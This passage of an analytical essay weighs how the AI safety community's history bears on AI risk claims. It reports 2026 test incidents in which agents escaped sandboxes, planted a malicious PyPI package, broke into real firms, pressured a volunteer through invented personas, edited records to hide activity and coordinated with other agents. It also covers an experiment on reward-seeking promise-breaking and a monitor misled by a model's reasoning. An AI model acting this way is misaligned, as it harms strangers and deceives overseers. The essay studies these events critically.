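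Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether until 1 July, although the Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, also describes the result as licensing in all but name.

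The White House finished its testing framework in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework remained secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group.

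Evidence clearly contributed to this change, because an administration that disliked regulation reversed itself soon after seeing what Mythos could do. But since February the administration had also been fighting Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of its models. To separate the two explanations, we can ask whether the administration would have treated an equally capable model from another company the same way. OpenAI's delay suggests that it might have, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Outsiders can't settle the question while the threshold is secret.

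Foucault's account is better at describing how the government got its way. Export controls exist to keep technology from leaving the country, and officials used them to decide what a domestic company could offer the public. But these rules, like the jury's, were not empty. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law did not fit this action well, and that the most obvious alternative was unavailable because the administration had cancelled the relevant rule in 2025.

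### A field built by safety engineers

AI safety could have begun with the people who investigate plane crashes. Safety engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and add protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. A field built on their methods would probably have focused at first on software already steering cars and reading medical scans, with independent inspectors and public accident reports. It could have treated a biased program as a defective product.

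Some researchers did pursue this alternative. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed safety engineering for advanced AI in 2013, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini list eleven later works that link the two fields. Much other research also fitted the description. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers from a search in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, problems like those engineers face when they test whether a part works in bad weather. The search was bound to find many such papers, since "robust" was one of its main terms and it left out forums such as LessWrong. But the review still shows that people were doing this work, whether or not they thought of themselves as part of a movement.

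Governments had considered this approach too. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. As Wang explains, it took its idea of safety from conventional safety science, recommended independent audits and counted discrimination as a harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later. President Biden's order of October 2023 still treated safety broadly, covering subjects from civil rights to biological weapons. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that was mainly about mass casualties and very costly damage, but the governor vetoed it.

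It is harder to say how close the engineers came to shaping the whole field. They had methods and publications, but no institute like MIRI or funder like Open Philanthropy. Their methods also might not have been enough, because engineers usually judge a machine under its normal operating conditions, and a general-purpose model hardly has any. The same program can write a wedding speech or look for holes in a bank's software. The British institute's work on safety cases in 2024 suggests that the engineers could have adapted.

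Even the narrowing of government policy depended less on Trump's 2024 election win than it may seem. If he had lost, the American institute might well have kept its name and the broader policy around it. But Britain's Labour government dropped bias from its institute's work without a change of leader at home, though it may have been trying to please Trump. And engineers would have had to deal with Mythos in any case, since a program that can break into a hospital's computers is a hazard by any definition.

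## What does this history show about whether AI risk claims are true?

If the hundreds of AI safety researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly got that opinion from one another, their number is much weaker evidence that one is likely than an outsider might think. Many of them learned about the danger from the same few books and websites, and many depend on the same funder. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who doesn't have close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company.

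### The debunking argument

A careful critic could argue as follows:

1. Most people in the AI safety community came to believe in AI catastrophe through the community's own forums, books and training programmes.
2. The community mostly recruits, funds and listens to people who already take the idea seriously, while people who doubt it stay away or leave.
3. The community would therefore have believed in catastrophe about as firmly even if catastrophe were very unlikely.
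4. If a group would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that the group holds it is little or no evidence for it.
5. The community's belief is therefore weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

This conclusion doesn't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Anyone who had counted the community's agreement as evidence should now rely on whatever else they know. Someone who has worked through the arguments herself loses less evidence, though she might ask who chose the arguments she read.

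The eugenicist views of some of the people behind these ideas do not make claims about AI risk false. If they did, we would have to reject much of statistics. Karl Pearson, who became the first professor of eugenics at University College London in 1911, also devised the chi-squared test. The test is sound even though his views on race were wrong, and medical researchers still use it to check whether a treatment works.

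### Critics and defenders

Gebru and Torres make neither argument. They are mainly concerned with the values behind the attempt to build AGI, which they trace to eugenics, and they argue that talk of "safety" helps AGI's builders evade accountability. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks that people can develop safety protocols for. This conclusion is an argument about safety, and many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with it.

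Their history would also be weak evidence against forecasts of doom. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both AI's "boosters" and its "doomers" to the same bundle of ideologies. If that is right, the shared ancestry can't explain why only the doomers expect a disaster, let alone show that they are wrong.

One more recent critique, *Whose Safety?*, uses the history to explain why safety researchers neglect racism, which is a claim about priorities. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but object that estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgments presented as measurements. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, connects research on existential risk with science fiction, transhumanism and the interests of technology companies. He also argues that software built to pursue a given goal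 would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Only this last point bears directly on whether the danger is real, and Bostrom had already argued that a machine might seek control as a means to some other goal.

The closest thing to the debunking argument comes from a 2025 paper, quoted by Transformer, about whether AI systems "scheme" against the people who use them. According to the paper, most reports of such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community, which creates a risk of groupthink. The paper compares this work with experiments in the 1970s, when psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. In 1979 one of those psychologists, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim had often been copying his teachers. The psychologists' enthusiasm was a good reason to check the films, but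 Terrace discovered his mistake from what he saw in them.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies to Torres that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that the real dispute is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some support for this. They used language models to extract the premises behind opinions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block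 manipulative messages from other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats fear of AI as merely an ideology, but it doesn't answer the debunker, because people's social circles can affect which forecasts they find plausible.

### Would the belief exist if it were false?

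When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, nobody could observe the kind of machine that worried Bostrom, so he relied on general arguments about goals and intelligence. Suppose advanced AI is easy to control, for a technical reason that researchers will discover only in 2030. Bostrom would still have written the same book, and his readers would have found it just as convincing. The debunker therefore has a strong case against the early belief.

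Members of the community sometimes changed their minds, though. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superhuman AI quickly, and Karnofsky publicly rejected the Singularity Institute's case before accepting much of it. Arguments probably persuaded both of them, although Karnofsky also became close to people who held the view he adopted.

Many in the community also made a testable prediction, that AI would advance much faster than most academics expected, and they were right. They were less accurate about what kind of AI would come first. MIRI had prepared for machines that rewrite their own code rather than programs that learn from billions of pages of human writing. Their success in predicting the speed of progress is evidence that they understood something about AI, but they could have been right about that without knowing whether AI can be controlled.

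### Did people outside the group reach it separately?

Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all warned about losing control of machines long before the community existed. Their warnings were not fully independent, because Turing knew Butler's work and had been Good's colleague. Wiener, however, came to worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose partly because of a draughts program, and independently of the Extropians. None of the four worked out how likely a catastrophe was.

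People who became worried later are harder to judge. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and didn't need the community's money when he began warning the public in 2023. The community's arguments had been in print for years by then, so he is unlikely to have thought of them all himself. But he could judge from his own knowledge whether they applied to the systems he had helped to invent. His agreement is stronger evidence than that of a student who joined a reading group on *Superintelligence*, but weaker than it would be if he had reached the same view without hearing the arguments.

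### Does the money filter the evidence?

A funder can influence what people know without suppressing any results, by choosing which questions researchers ask. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and a researcher who suspects a danger is serious can probably win a grant more easily than one who suspects it isn't.

Transformer gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what a neural network is doing by examining its insides. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained more lightheartedly why academics had joined in: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Coefficient Giving, which supports the field, is also Transformer's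 main funder, so its money evidently doesn't prevent all criticism of that field.

Philanthropists tend to pay for studies of danger, while AI companies are readier to release good news about their products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications. A researcher who expects these staff to refuse permission may never start the project. Nobody knows how far the philanthropists' and companies' biases cancel out.

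Published results are easier to judge when readers know how many results they were chosen from. Anthropic (2026) provided an unusually good figure of this kind in September. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, it searched about 481 million records of their activity and found four incidents and no others of similar severity. A much smaller search in July had missed one of the four. Readers can now be fairly confident that Anthropic didn't pick four cases out of hundreds, although only Anthropic could repeat the search.

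### Can anyone check the claim without trusting the group?

Until recently, an outsider could do little more than read the arguments and judge them. The incidents of 2026 changed this for part of the claim.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. In each of the three incidents, a Claude model had to find a secret piece of text on the computer of a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly, so it did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's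 database.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clues that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it finish the exercise. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode.

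These cases show that an AI system can harm strangers while pursuing a task, without wanting to or being asked to. Wiener feared something very similar. They also show that people may not notice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies in the first three cases had discovered the intrusions before that week in July.

In the four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, tried to hide what they had done, or worked with other agents. The models were running without the safeguards in the public versions. Newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

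The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is less reassuring about the same model. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. One agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, some of which found and used what it had left behind. Anthropic's four cases had included no such concealment or cooperation. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it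 couldn't determine how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

Several people at this institute helped write the paper that compared research on scheming to the ape experiments, so not everyone there expected AI to misbehave. The institute has also hired people from the AI safety community. But the first alarm came from ordinary security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network without relying on any theory of superintelligence.

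Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, but the companies should not be counted as separate confirmations. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, notes that the testing company Irregular ran the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies and was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model internet access. The cases show that models from several companies will misuse such an opening, but they provide little evidence of how often one occurs.

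OpenAI's case is better evidence that a model will find its own way past restrictions. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown weakness. METR then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, without payment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them.

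METR is independent of OpenAI's management but not of the AI safety community. It began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded, and Transformer reports that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and similar organisations. It has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and the British institute intends to ask it for a review. If METR's staff share a mistaken idea about why models do such things, that mistake could appear in all three investigations. Outsiders can look for such a mistake in one case, because Anthropic has published the full record of the PyPI incident.

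It seems unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions commentators who wondered whether they were. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and would cost their makers business. Anthropic also published its September report while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, although a company in that position has legal reasons not to hide bad news.

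### An experiment on reward-seeking

People in AI safety had long predicted that a machine trained with rewards might learn to please whoever gives the rewards instead of doing what its makers intend. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model that has learned to get good marks and one that has learned to be honest will both be honest as long as honesty gets good marks.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task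 finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward. This supports the prediction better than another essay warning about AI could, because the effect of expected reward might have stayed the same or shrunk. But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main programming tests. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is also much less serious than an AI taking over the world.

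The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a non-profit that belongs to the AI safety community, so they share its ancestry. Outsiders can't get the unreleased versions of o3, but they can repeat the method on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and on which Højmark and colleagues also tested it. Such checks are still rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and one person did all the coding, but the true share of papers that cite one is unlikely to be above about 28 percent.

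### From break-ins to extinction

Neither the incidents nor the experiment shows that AI is likely to kill everyone. An illustration with invented numbers may help to explain why. Suppose extinction requires three things: AI systems do serious harm that nobody asked for, they become powerful enough to overcome human resistance, and people fail to fix the problem in time. At the start of 2026 an outsider gives the first a 50 percent chance. She gives each of the others 20 percent, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

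0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent

The incidents persuade her to raise the first figure to 95 percent:

0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038, or 3.8 percent

Her estimate has almost doubled, but more evidence for the first step could not raise it above 4 percent. To go higher, she would need evidence about the other two steps. She might find some in Anthropic's earliest incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. That suggests people may not always catch problems in time, though the improvement in newer models suggests developers can sometimes fix them.

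Müller and Spielkamp would rightly object if she presented 3.8 percent as a measurement. The arithmetic only shows which part of the claim the new evidence supports. For the rest, she still has to rely on arguments developed mostly by members of the community whose judgement is in question.

### Sceptics and companies have histories too

Many academics in the 2010s dismissed the danger because the people who talked about it seemed odd. They would have done so whether or not the danger was real, so their disbelief was no better as evidence than the community's belief. An outsider would have learned very little from a survey of how many people were on each side.

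Sceptics also have employers and funders. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, and Meta wanted to build and sell AI. Gebru's institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which care a great deal about social justice. Mírian Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics. These ties don't make the sceptics wrong, and LeCun and Gebru both have evidence that doesn't depend on who pays them. LeCun knows from his own work how neural networks behave, and Gebru measured the errors of commercial software herself.

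People can check LeCun's optimistic claims. He told Lex Fridman that every technological breakthrough leads to countermeasures, in a game of cat and mouse. As he would expect, when researchers tested Anthropic's new monitors, which can block an agent while it works, they reliably caught the behaviour seen in Anthropic's incidents. But a monitor that reviewed records afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers hid the model's written reasoning from that monitor, it flagged about half of them. The monitor, itself a Claude model, had apparently accepted Mythos 5's justification that nothing was real.

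Companies have reasons to encourage some fears and play down others. Müller and Spielkamp point out that talk of extinction costs a company little, because if AI stays under control the company's profits are safe, and if everyone dies profits won't matter. Rules about discrimination or energy use would cost the company money now. This may explain why some executives prefer to discuss superintelligence, but their motives aren't evidence that superintelligence is harmless.

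A company's bad news about its own product generally deserves more trust than its good news, because the company has less reason to invent bad news. Anthropic is a partial exception because it presents itself as the responsible AI company, and in its September report it used the incidents to argue for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Its finding that Mythos 5 behaved recklessly therefore supports its political position, though it also embarrasses the company. Its finding that newer models behave better helps its business, so outsiders should want to check that finding first.

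### What the history does explain

This history is more useful for explaining why people studied some dangers and neglected others than for judging whether claims about AI risk are true. *Whose Safety?* found that 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of 254 papers about race, three described racial harm in the language of safety.

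Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro, say that this neglect follows from the field's eugenic roots. More immediate explanations include what funders wanted and what researchers could measure on a computer. One could test the claim by looking at safety papers by engineers with no connection to transhumanism or effective altruism. If those engineers ignored race just as often, the eugenic roots would probably not be the reason.

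Müller and Spielkamp describe another neglected danger. Human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then be unable to cooperate with others against a global threat. They think longtermists pay less attention to this path than to misaligned AI because it has more steps and is harder to model. Their suggestion needs more evidence, as they admit, but it would explain a gap in the research without implying that misaligned AI is safe.

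The history also helps readers understand the field's vocabulary. As Grba points out, Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that never makes much technological progress. A reader who sees an expert's 10 percent estimate for "existential catastrophe" needs to know which of these the expert meant.

People still choose words that imply an explanation of the behaviour they describe. The British institute called its agents' behaviour "unsanctioned", while in Osmonbekov's headline Meta's agents had "gone rogue". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior". "Rogue" suggests a rebel, whereas a genie does exactly what someone wished for, with results they didn't want. "Genie" fits most of the evidence better, because the agents were trying to complete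 the tasks people had set them.

Finally, history can show where many people are likely to make the same mistake. Anthropic's July account relied too much on what its models wrote about themselves, and anyone who studies AI mainly by reading such statements could be misled too. Brennan lists assumptions that Yudkowsky shares with the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. Both think, for instance, that the future will become very strange very soon. If AI progress stopped next year and didn't resume for a century, they would both be wrong, even though a survey would have counted them as experts on opposite sides.
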